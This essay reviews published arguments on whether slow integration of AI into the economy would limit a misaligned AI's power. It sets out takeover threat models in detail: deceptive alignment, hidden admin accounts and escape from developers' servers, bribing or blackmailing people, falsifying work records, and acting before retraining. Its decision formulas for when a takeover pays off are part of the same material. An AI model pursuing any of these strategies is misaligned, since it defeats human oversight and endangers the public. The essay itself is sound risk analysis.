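# Whether limited integration into the economy constrains a misaligned AI

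## The question and the terms it needs

Some people argue that an AI with harmful goals could seize little power if it controlled little of the economy. Developers have made AI systems more capable much faster than companies and governments have given them control of power grids, payment systems or factories, so such an AI would control little that it could use to do harm. Others reply that a capable AI could break into systems it had not been given control of, or get people to do what it could not do itself by paying, persuading or tricking them.

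If the first view is right, a society can keep the danger small by handing things over to AI slowly, whatever the laboratories develop. If the second is right, moving slowly helps much less, and perhaps mainly protects against accidents.

### What a misaligned AI is

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two ways one can arise. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When they moved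 the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Misalignment is different from error. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) illustrates the difference with a system designed to make money on the stock market. If the system loses money because it misjudged which shares would rise, it has made an error while pursuing the goal its designers gave it. Carlsmith compares this to an employee giving a bad presentation. A misaligned system, which may be very capable, is more like an employee who steals from the company.

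The question is whether limited integration into the economy would constrain an AI that is assumed to be misaligned. How often developers will produce such systems is a separate question, and answering it would not establish what one of them could do.

The question is about misaligned systems in particular because, for faulty ones, the claim that "an AI that runs little can seize little" is close to obviously true. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list plain malfunction beside misalignment as a possible trigger for loss of control, and a faulty AI in charge of a power grid could clearly do great harm. But it would do that harm through the grid and would not try to take control of other systems. Carlsmith makes the general point that an AI that does not seek power can cause a lot of damage, but the power it already has limits that damage,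 and it will not resist when people step in.

The dispute is about AI systems that would try to gain more power than they started with. Carlsmith argues that a system able to plan strategically would often have reason to do so, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. But he calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on a large scale.

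### Capability and integration

Capability is what a model can do. Integration is the degree to which people have let AI run or act in working systems in the economy. A chatbot that can work out a household's tax return correctly has a capability, even if the household never lets it deal with the tax office or the bank. An AI that can do almost nothing except reorder a supermarket's milk is still integrated if it places the order every night without a manager's approval.

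The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the two separately in its account of how people might lose control of AI. It names three conditions: the systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they "have or can gain the access" to cause harm. Most of the disagreement is about the words "have or can gain". People decide what access to give an AI, but the access it can gain depends partly on its own abilities, so the third condition may not be independent of the first. Someone who relies on slow integration for safety is assuming that the two conditions are mostly independent.

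Integration also has more than one dimension. The same report divides an AI's surroundings into the importance of the systems it touches, the channels and resources through which it can affect the world, and the actions it is authorised to take. Stix and colleagues compare two military AIs, one that only scans and transliterates archive documents and one that works in a targeting system. Both are "AI in the military" and would score the same in a survey that counted adoption by sector, even though the first could lose some historical records and the second could get people killed.

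### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is an AI model that someone has given tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. People also have fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake takes effect.

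The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as one to look up how many boxes of an item are in stock. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is done or somebody stops it. What an agent can do therefore depends on which requests the surrounding software will carry out, as well as on how well the model chooses them.

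To use anything that belongs to someone, the agent also needs credentials, meaning a password, key or digital token that identifies the account to a computer system. Permissions determine what that account may do. Stix and colleagues use a social media site to illustrate how tools and permissions work together. To post, an agent needs both a connection to the site and permission to publish. An agent with a connection may be allowed only to read posts.

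Some tools matter far more than others. An agent that can send e-mail can communicate with people and organisations outside the system it works in. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges, which are the rights an account holds to read, change or delete things. An agent with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer's knowledge. A list of an agent's initial permissions can therefore understate what it could do later, because it can use some of those permissions to gain others.

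Casper and Mindermann include this among the hazards of agents, which may pick up or use more than their tasks require, through their tools or through other agents that pass work to them. They add that when several agents work together, it can be unclear which one acted, or on whose authority.

### Three routes to power

An AI could gain control of something in three ways. Granted access is access to systems, money or machines that people have deliberately given it. Acquired access is access it gets without anyone deciding to give it. It can also work through human intermediaries, people who act for it because it has paid, persuaded, deceived or coerced them. For example, a misaligned AI might find its goals easier to reach if it controlled what goes in and out of a retailer's large warehouse.

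In the simplest case, the retailer's managers give an AI agent an account in the stock system and permission to direct the conveyor belts, robots and lorries, and the remaining staff pick whatever items appear on the screen. This is delegation, a decision by people to let an AI act in a system on their behalf. The AI has control from the first day without needing to hack anything or deceive anyone, and its first harmful instructions would look like all its other instructions.

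Suppose the retailer is more careful and uses the agent only to answer customers' e-mails. The agent finds a warehouse manager's password in an old message, or a flaw in the software that links the customer records to the stock system, and uses it to log in. Nobody decided that it should have this access. How useful the access is depends on how long it lasts. The agent could lose it when the manager changes the password, unless it has already created a second administrator account that nobody knows about. That account would give it a foothold, which is a lasting position in a system from which an AI can act or gain more access.

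In Carlsmith's examples, a laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can simply shut it down, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world might be very hard to get rid of.

Suppose finally that the warehouse runs on paper and forklift trucks, so there is no computer system to log in to. An AI with an e-mail account and some money could pay a shift supervisor to put twenty pallets on a different lorry. It could also pose as head office and order the change, or threaten to reveal one of the supervisor's secrets. The supervisor need not know that an AI is involved. Carlsmith's list of ways an AI might use human labour includes payment, promises, persuasion and blackmail.

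In practice the routes overlap. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more tools and permissions. That access is formally granted, but if the user gave it because the AI deceived them, it makes more sense to count the user as an intermediary, since a rule about what companies may delegate would not have covered it.

Slow integration affects the three routes unequally. It cuts granted access directly, almost by definition. Its effect on acquired access is less obvious, because that route depends on how much of the economy runs on machines controlled over a network, which is considerably more than runs on AI. Carlsmith notes that an AI could control automated infrastructure much more easily than infrastructure that needs human labour. A warehouse full of robots is therefore a much more useful target than one full of forklifts, even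 if the software that normally runs the robots contains no AI. Keeping AI out of control rooms also does little to stop it from working through human intermediaries, as long as it can e-mail them instructions and get money.

### Damage, takeover and extinction

An AI that gained power in these ways could bring about any of three outcomes. Serious damage is great harm that people can eventually contain and recover from, even if they suffer heavy losses. Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control that humans cannot take back. Extinction means that no humans are left. Takeover need not involve extinction, since people might live on for a long time in a world they no longer run.

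Writers on the subject often mix these up. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic cost. They sorted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Eight described great damage that people could eventually contain, and the other four ended in human extinction.

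They rank "deviations" below both groups. One example is a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The boundary is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure they took from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation.

That is a usable minimum for what "serious" means, but the scheme has two gaps. Stix and colleagues left out the disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain, so the scheme has no clear place for a takeover that people survive. They also used the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish an enormous but brief harm from a permanent one, which is roughly the difference between damage and takeover.

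Carlsmith separates them into different premises of his argument. One is that misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Another, which could be false even if the first is true, is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. He adds that this could happen without any single system becoming dominant. Many AIs could compete with one another and still leave humans without power, and an AI's main route to power might be largely peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want.

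The outcomes also require different amounts of power. An AI may need only a few hours inside one important system to do serious damage, and losing access afterwards would not undo the harm. To take over, it would have to keep control while people who understand what has happened try to remove it, and it would need people or machines to keep its computers running throughout.

Causing human extinction seems to require still more. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI might become self-sufficient, which means having enough machines and industry to maintain and expand itself without human labour. It seems to Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, that AI would need this before it could drive humanity fully extinct. That is persuasive for an AI whose goals require it to outlast us, but an AI indifferent to its own survival would need only the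 means to kill everyone.

So the answer for one outcome may not hold for the others. For decades, a shortage of capable robots might prevent an AI from causing human extinction without making a nationwide blackout any harder to cause. A government that let an AI run its power grid would make the blackout easy, but the AI would still be far from a takeover if engineers could cut it off and restore power by hand.

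## The argument that an AI without delegated control is weak

### Lee's argument from physical resources

Timothy B. Lee, a technology reporter, made a simple version of the argument in his newsletter, Understanding AI, in 2023. He wrote that nobody can control the world without things like manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start out controlling none of them. Superior intelligence would help it get them, but Lee thought it far from obvious that intelligence alone would be enough.

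The AI would also need people to keep itself running. Lee pointed out that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI that killed or drove away the people who do this work would eventually lose its electricity.

In the discussion under the essay, one reader offered the European conquest of North America as an example of a more intelligent group overpowering another. The reply was that the Europeans were not inherently smarter but had brought cannons, muskets and diseases, and that a party without modern tools would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. On this view, a new AI is like the party without tools. The comparison is less reassuring than it seems because an AI would start out in an economy full of factories that take orders over the internet, while that party would have landed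 on a continent with no gunsmiths.

Lee concluded that people should avoid putting AI in control of weapons and other key infrastructure, rather than try to prevent the creation of hostile AI. He admitted that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do this. If it worked, the policy would have a large advantage over trying to give AI the right goals, because it is much easier to check whether a power station takes instructions from an AI than to check what the AI is trying to achieve.

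The weakest step in Lee's argument is the claim that a rogue AI starts with nothing. It would own nothing, but many systems already direct people without anyone thinking of them as AI in charge. Another reader gave the example of an AI that broke into the computers behind Google Maps and routed large numbers of drivers so as to block deliveries or keep people from polling places. The reply was that it is hard to see how traffic jams would lead to world takeover. Both points seem right. Lee's argument is fairly persuasive about takeover but much less so about serious damage, which does not require lasting control.

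Holden Karnofsky disagrees, arguing in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a large population of AIs could build up the resources they lack. Lee thinks people would notice and stop them.

### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed a fuller version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that people who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) confuse power with intelligence. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

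The fear of losing control of AI has two steps: more capable systems gain more power, and systems with enough power escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who fear superintelligence have more or less given up on blocking the first step, and so try to make powerful systems safe by giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but want to stop that increase from giving AI systems more power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, external to the system.

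They think one such limit already exists, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

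One reason for the caution is that tools that do well in tests can fail in use. The health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool had partly been predicting what the doctor already knew. Caution also slowed the development of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers had to show that the cars were safe in easy conditions before moving to harder ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself.

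This is decent evidence that people have been slow to hand over important decisions, but weaker evidence that they will stay slow. Hospitals and courts may have kept their old statistical models partly because those worked about as well as the alternatives. That reason would not apply to an agent that could do a whole department's work. Narayanan and Kapoor say the reasons for the lag need more study. They also leave out military AI, since much of it is classified, though weapons were the first thing Lee wanted to keep away from AI.

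Slow adoption also limits only the access that people grant to an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to saying so in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They explained that their prediction of slow effects on jobs rests on slow adoption, but that their view of misuse does not, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They had human attackers in mind, but the same is true of a misaligned AI that breaks into a hospital's network, since it can do so without the hospital having adopted it.

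Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience against attacks, meaning the capacity of systems to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2025 essay, they proposed that better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure would protect against misaligned AI as well as criminals. That may well be true, but somebody still has to build these defenses. In 2026 they still counted schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the many under-defended systems, and they called the US government's efforts on resilience underwhelming.

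### Trust earned in small matters

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous AI would get important work. They argue that long before anyone let it make consequential decisions, it would have to perform reliably where less was at stake. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than let it run a factory.

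The argument works well for systems that are clumsy or take instructions too literally, but less well for a misaligned AI that understands what people want and behaves well until it has enough power to stop.

Suppose a retailer lets an AI place 10,000 small orders, and every one is correct. If mistakes happen at random, at the same rate for small and large orders, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is a good reason to trust the AI with larger orders. But a misaligned AI that was waiting for more control before acting against the retailer would also have placed all 10,000 correctly. If the managers had thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that their AI was of this kind rather than honest and competent, they should still think so afterwards, because both kinds would have produced the same record. Yet they give the AI control of the warehouses because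 of that record.

Narayanan and Kapoor know about this problem, which researchers call deceptive alignment. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception, and there are further defences outside the model if detection fails. These measures may be enough, but safety would then depend on them, and the AI's good record would contribute very little. Narayanan and Kapoor say that developers routinely test for deception, but we cannot infer from this how much of it they catch.

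Gradual promotion would still help somewhat, because it gives investigators time and the company may replace the model before it gains much power. The company could also test the AI with a fake opportunity to seize power, although this works only if the AI cannot tell that the opportunity is fake.

Some of the outside controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend do not depend on judging the AI's motives. One is the security principle of least privilege, giving an account only the access its task requires. Another is the circuit breaker, which automatically stops a system when it passes a safety threshold. If the retailer's payment software rejects any order above $500, it does so whether or not the AI is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful about having a person approve every action, since that person tends to start approving actions without scrutiny.

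### Fewer chances, less reason to try

An AI that would like to take over might still decide not to try. Carlsmith analyses when trying would be rational. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about results in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to be worthwhile. It then compares its best plan for taking over with the best it could do without taking over.

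According to Carlsmith, the choice depends on five things: how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much it would value the result of a successful one, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure. Put roughly as a bet, let *W* be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, less whatever it dislikes doing to get there. Let *L* be the value of a failed attempt, *B* the value of the best alternative and *p* the chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile if

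*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L* > *B*, which is the same as *p* > (*B* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

If a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and not trying at 40, it needs a better than 40% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. An AI that already ran the power grid and the payment system might estimate its chance at 50% and try. If it had only an e-mail account, it might estimate 5% and continue its assigned work.

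Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI risk skip this comparison by assuming an AI so capable that it could easily take over in many different ways. One example from these arguments is an AI that wants to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to check repeatedly that it has made one. Carlsmith replies that this plan would look much less appealing if the attempt carried even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed.

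Restricting access can also help by ruling out some of an AI's possible plans. An AI with dozens of plans can probably find one that doesn't involve anything it objects to. But if every remaining plan requires lying to people, training that has made it averse to lying might stop it, even if that training was fairly crude.

But a low chance of success deters an AI only if it has something to lose. Suppose it expects its developers to retrain away its present goals next week. The alternative to a takeover may then be worth 2 to it instead of 40, and a 5% chance of success is worth taking. Restrictions lower the AI's chance of success, but they can also give it less reason to behave well if they leave it able to achieve almost nothing by doing so. Carlsmith suggests that people could try to make the peaceful alternative more satisfying to the AI.

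Whether an AI tries to take over also depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. An overconfident AI could try, fail, and still cause a blackout. A patient AI may notice that companies give AI more access every year. If its chances are 5% now but likely to be 50% in five years, it has reason to wait and behave well in the meantime. Slow integration would then delay the attempt, but the AI would still have a reason to make it.

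Limited access also does not discourage every kind of power-seeking equally. Carlsmith's framework includes smaller steps, such as interfering with a shutdown or escaping from the developer's computers. Controlling a power grid would make little difference to an AI's chances of copying itself to a rented server.

### What a very strong AI would still need from people

Most of these arguments assume that the AI is weak in some respect, but the economist Thompson (2026) drops this assumption in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. He asks when it would stop short of taking everything, through a series of cases in which the humans' position gets steadily worse.

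Thompson begins with an AI that people can still punish by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI profits most from stealing zinc without being punished, less from buying it, and least from stealing it and being punished. It will therefore buy zinc if it expects people to punish theft. People will punish a theft only if they would lose more from the theft than from punishing it, so they leave small thefts unpunished. Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime. It seems more worrying with an AI, which could build up a good deal of power through thefts that are each too small to be worth punishing.

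In the next case the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs just as strong control the neighbouring areas, and people can move some of their production there. The local AI can take everything now, which gains it *S*, but people will then leave and it will get only a smaller amount, *s*, in each later period. Or it can take a moderate amount, *T*, every period, and they will stay. Its choice depends on its patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain today. Moderation pays if

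δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* at 100, *T* at 40 and *s* at 10, for instance, δ must be at least two thirds.

Thompson then considers a case without rivals, where people have nowhere to go. The same inequality applies, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing. He takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments. A ruler with a secure hold on a country shares in whatever its people produce, and so gains more by taxing them than by plundering them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan. He also warns against trying to make AI safer by building systems that care only about the short term, because such a system would have more reason to plunder if it became powerful anyway.

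Thompson accepts that the ruling AI might enslave people, though he thinks it would then provide food, healthcare and education if these increased their output. By then the AI has already taken over, so its dependence on human work affects only how it treats people. This part of the model therefore gives little reason to think that limited integration would prevent a takeover.

In the worst case, the AI has one opportunity to take from people and no stake in their future. It would steal anything they produced for sale, so they produce only enough to live on, which is hardly worth stealing. The AI can then leave them alone or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. It will pay if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much to it as what it could do instead. If it is too impatient to wait for the zinc, people remain at subsistence.

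This result depends on what the model lets the AI do. In the one-opportunity case, Thompson does not let the AI force people to work, although an AI that no government can resist could presumably do so. He also assumes that it can ignore people without losing anything, which would not be true if it wanted the land they live on.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and it is impatient. But this holds in the model only if the AI depends on what people make. The number *s* is low only because the AI gets less zinc when people leave or stop working. If robots ran some of the mines, *s* might rise from 10 to 25, and moderation would require a δ of at least 0.8. If robots could bring in 40 without human help, as much as the AI gets through moderation, δ would have to be 1. Since δ is always less than 1 by definition,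 no amount of patience would then restrain the AI.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from people but might do them great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution, and he suggests that people could pay it to do less harm. It is hard to see what they could pay with, since the AI would have no use for their work and could take anything else they owned that it wanted.

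### What these arguments assume

Some form of the argument can therefore hold for a very powerful AI, but not for one that does not need people. Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Thompson all assume that the AI needs something people supply, whether labour, zinc or permission to act. Carlsmith's framework does not assume this, but if the AI needed nothing from people, restricting its access would do little to lower its chance of success.

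They also have to assume that the AI cannot soon get the same thing elsewhere. Lee, like Narayanan and Kapoor, assumes that it cannot quickly steal or buy what nobody has given it. Thompson accepts that it could steal whatever exists, and assumes only that it cannot replace the people who will produce more.

The argument also depends on people noticing what the AI is doing while they can still withhold something it needs, which is difficult if it behaves well until the last moment. They must then keep withholding it even when a competitor profits by providing it. If all these conditions hold, an AI can be highly capable and still weak. But the more capable it is, the better it will be at hiding its intentions and finding substitutes for whatever people withhold, so capability and power may not stay as separate as the argument assumes.

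## The argument that a capable AI could build its own base

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to show in 2022 how AIs could find those substitutes. On his blog, Cold Takes, he asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason", which he left to other essays, developers keep producing AI systems that plan and do research about as well as people, and that cooperate to overthrow humanity. He claimed that such AIs could defeat the whole world, even if nobody had put them in charge of robots or weapons.

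The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar case about AI with abilities far beyond any human's, but Karnofsky thought AIs with roughly the skills of a well-paid professional would be enough if there were very many of them.

### 300 million copies

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it afterwards, so a developer that can afford to train one can afford to run many. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need, and adjusted them for AI that arrives around 2036. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would use 10¹⁴ operations per second:

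10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies of the AI for a year with as much computing power as it had used for training. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

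A reader of Cold Takes objected that the developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that a company that had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. Computing also gets cheaper, so somebody would soon be able to pay for both.

That is a fair answer, but the number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If developers could train the same system with 10²⁶ operations, and running it took as much compute as before, they could run about 32,000 copies, roughly the staff of a large company. The number would rise again if each copy needed less compute, and Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money for more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently. He thought they could soon number billions, with an economy of their own at least as large as the human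 one. The initial number of copies therefore matters less than whether anything stops the AIs from multiplying.

The copies might also be hard to use. A drug company that acquired a million new researchers would have to decide what each should work on, and their discoveries would still have to go through years of trials. If competitors caught up within a year or two, the first developer might never find useful work for 300 million copies. But a takeover might require far fewer.

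### A headquarters out of reach

People could switch off AIs that ran on a company's servers. Karnofsky accepted that this would make things harder for the AIs, and thought they would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment.

Karnofsky argued that AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money from research and financial trading. He compared them to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as numerous as we are and growing fast, who were trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet. We would surely worry about them. The comparison shows that attackers can do harm without being present, but he assumes that they are as numerous as we are, which is one of the points in dispute.

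In Karnofsky's account, the AIs might deceive or blackmail people into helping them, or sincerely promise to treat their helpers well after the takeover. They would give these allies inventions or trading strategies to make money with, and the allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names. The AIs' headquarters would therefore look to the authorities like some person's property.

The AIs might instead find security flaws at the company that runs them and falsify the records of their work. The company would believe that its AIs were making money for it while the AIs used its server farm as their headquarters. Either way, the AIs would go on buying computing power and building factories until they had enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack them, just as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today.

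Karnofsky expected companies to put AI to work throughout the economy, which would make all this easier. But he also considered a world in which people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computing power, and he thought it was in many ways more dangerous. He described it, in a phrase borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, make money by trading and rent more servers, all while looking to outsiders like a small trading firm. It would also have little competition for the servers, because there would be few other AIs.

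A reader of Understanding AI reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. The reader expected that in an economy full of AIs, businesses would already have taken the easy profits and defenders would already have fixed the security flaws, so a rogue AI would find little to exploit.

Restricting AI's integration for safety could therefore leave more opportunities for the first AI that escapes, but only if the restrictions also prevent defensive uses. A government could keep AI from operating power stations and still use it to find flaws in their software.

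Karnofsky's argument also requires the AIs to cooperate. Readers asked why systems with different goals would do so, and he admitted there was no clear answer, but he thought cooperation reasonably likely if developers trained them all in similar ways. The assumption of cooperation matters less in the scenario where people hold AI back, because all the AIs in it are copies of one system.

### Lee's reply

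Lee knew of Karnofsky's essay when he wrote his own for Understanding AI in 2023, and he responded to it in the discussion below his piece. He found it hard to accept that AIs would develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation, and asked what an AI would do with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers.

A misaligned AI can't simply hire people and build factories for killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. Workers with the right skills are hard to find, and they will work out what they are making. Some will report it, and the government will shut the factory down before it has made enough robots to be dangerous.

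On a remote Pacific island, the AI could avoid the planning office, but it would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. The AI could also pay people to set up small secret workshops around the world. Lee thought these workshops might produce many small arms, but that a global war would require heavier weapons and therefore larger sites.

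Lee allowed the AI far fewer workers than Karnofsky did, but that hardly affects the argument, since even 300 million remote workers could not do physical work such as pouring concrete. The trillion dollars is a bigger problem for him, because an AI with that much money could have its human allies buy companies that already have permits, factories and trained staff, with a real chief executive to meet the authorities. The staff might still become suspicious when the company changed what it made, but a company that already made drones would not have to change much.

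The reader who imagined an AI misdirecting drivers through Google Maps argued that it would not need loyal helpers, and gave a second example. An AI that hacked the computer directing workers in an Amazon warehouse could send any product anywhere without the workers knowing. It could then phone the recipients in a faked voice and persuade them to unpack and assemble toy robots or drones, which it would control.

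This partly answers Lee's point about suspicious workers, who are much less likely to notice a plot if each sees only a few of the boxes. But a warehouse can send out only what it holds, and someone will eventually count the stock. Lee was as sceptical of this method as of the traffic jams, and he seems right that an AI could not use it to assemble a modern army, though it might well get the parts for an act of sabotage.

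Karnofsky also suggested that the AIs might not need an army. They might use biological weapons, or break into so many computer systems that they could disable or control other people's equipment. Unsuspecting manufacturers might also build robots with hidden flaws that let the AIs take control later. Lee's objections are much weaker against these methods. A laboratory is easier to hide than a tank factory, and breaking into computers requires no construction that would need a permit. AI systems have also become much better at breaking into computers since Karnofsky wrote.

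Lee later argued in Understanding AI that an AI would have trouble persuading people to help it. People are easiest to persuade when they trust the person they are talking to, preferably face to face, and an AI would start without friends and could not meet anyone in person. If a stranger kept asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, he expected the company to tell them to stop answering. A reader questioned whether large organisations had been that good at resisting phishing e-mails. The objection is fair for stolen passwords, which may take only one careless employee, but a loyal ally is harder to get. For many tasks, though, an AI with money could hire people instead, as agents already do online.

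People who noticed the base would still have to act. Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but he pointed out that people in revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. A reader replied that humans could mobilize just as quickly against an AI. Civil wars divide people with competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and would have reason to unite against it. But they would first have to agree that a takeover was under way, and a headquarters that officially belonged to a trading firm would make that easy to doubt.

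### A base that a government builds

Governments play a small part in Karnofsky's scenario, but they could change it greatly. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Even if the price fell far by 2036, a government would probably direct such a project or pay for much of it. The United States and China might each see a threat to their existence if the other alone had human-level AI.

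In that position, a government might move its AI research to fortified sites with their own power supply. The staff might have little contact with outsiders and put the nation's interests above humanity's. Such a site would already have most of what an AI headquarters needs. People would knowingly build and defend it for the AIs because they feared a foreign rival, so the AIs would not have to bribe or deceive anyone to get it. After years of real espionage and sabotage, these people might also dismiss a warning about their own AI as an enemy trick.

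This avoids Lee's objection, since permits and workers who might talk are little protection against a project that the government has ordered and classified. But the danger again depends on access that humans gave the AI, and a government that kept its AIs out of its weapons programmes would have prevented it.

The rivalry also makes Karnofsky's scenario harder to predict. A government falling behind might steal the AI or bomb the site. The leading government might put its AIs to work on drones, mines and surveillance, which would give it an advantage over a rival sooner than scientific research would. War might interrupt an AI's plans or leave people too divided to respond to them.

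### Routes that nobody can list

Lee ended his reply by admitting that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rest nearly their whole argument on that possibility. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book's central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default.

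*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish. A weaker player cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since that would require playing at least as well as Stockfish, but can easily predict that Stockfish will win. By the same reasoning, nobody should expect to be able to describe how a superintelligence would get around permits and suspicious workers.

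The AI would not have to be better than people at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that some humans understand some positions better than Stockfish does but still lose to it. Stockfish's rating is about 3700, and the human record is 2882. A similar program, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down.

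But two pawns are a small handicap, and the argument from limited integration is that an AI would start with a very large one. With only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces, Stockfish would lose to any competent amateur, however many moves ahead it calculated. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that in the real world an AI can acquire more resources, but the chess analogy doesn't show how easy that would be.

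*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives reasons to think a capable AI could easily build its own base. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, doubts that language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain's learning method, that needs remarkably little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system. He thinks superintelligence would follow within about two years of the method first showing any promise, and perhaps immediately.

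If Byrnes is right, limited integration would not protect us, because he expects the new kind of AI to become superintelligent before anyone deploys it. Its developers would have little need for early revenue, since their computing costs would be low, and they would gain more from improving the system than from selling it. The AI would then escape onto the internet in a world much like today's.

Byrnes calls the opportunities a capable AI would find "free energy", an idea he takes from Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They include unguarded computer chips, profitable trades that nobody has made, and people whom nobody has yet manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use these up first. Byrnes replies that the amount of free energy depends on how capable the AI looking for it is. Even after mediocre AIs had worked everywhere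 for five years, he argues, a far more capable one would find opportunities they had missed, and could outbid or overpower the mediocre AIs. He therefore thinks that integrating AI quickly would offer no more protection than integrating it slowly.

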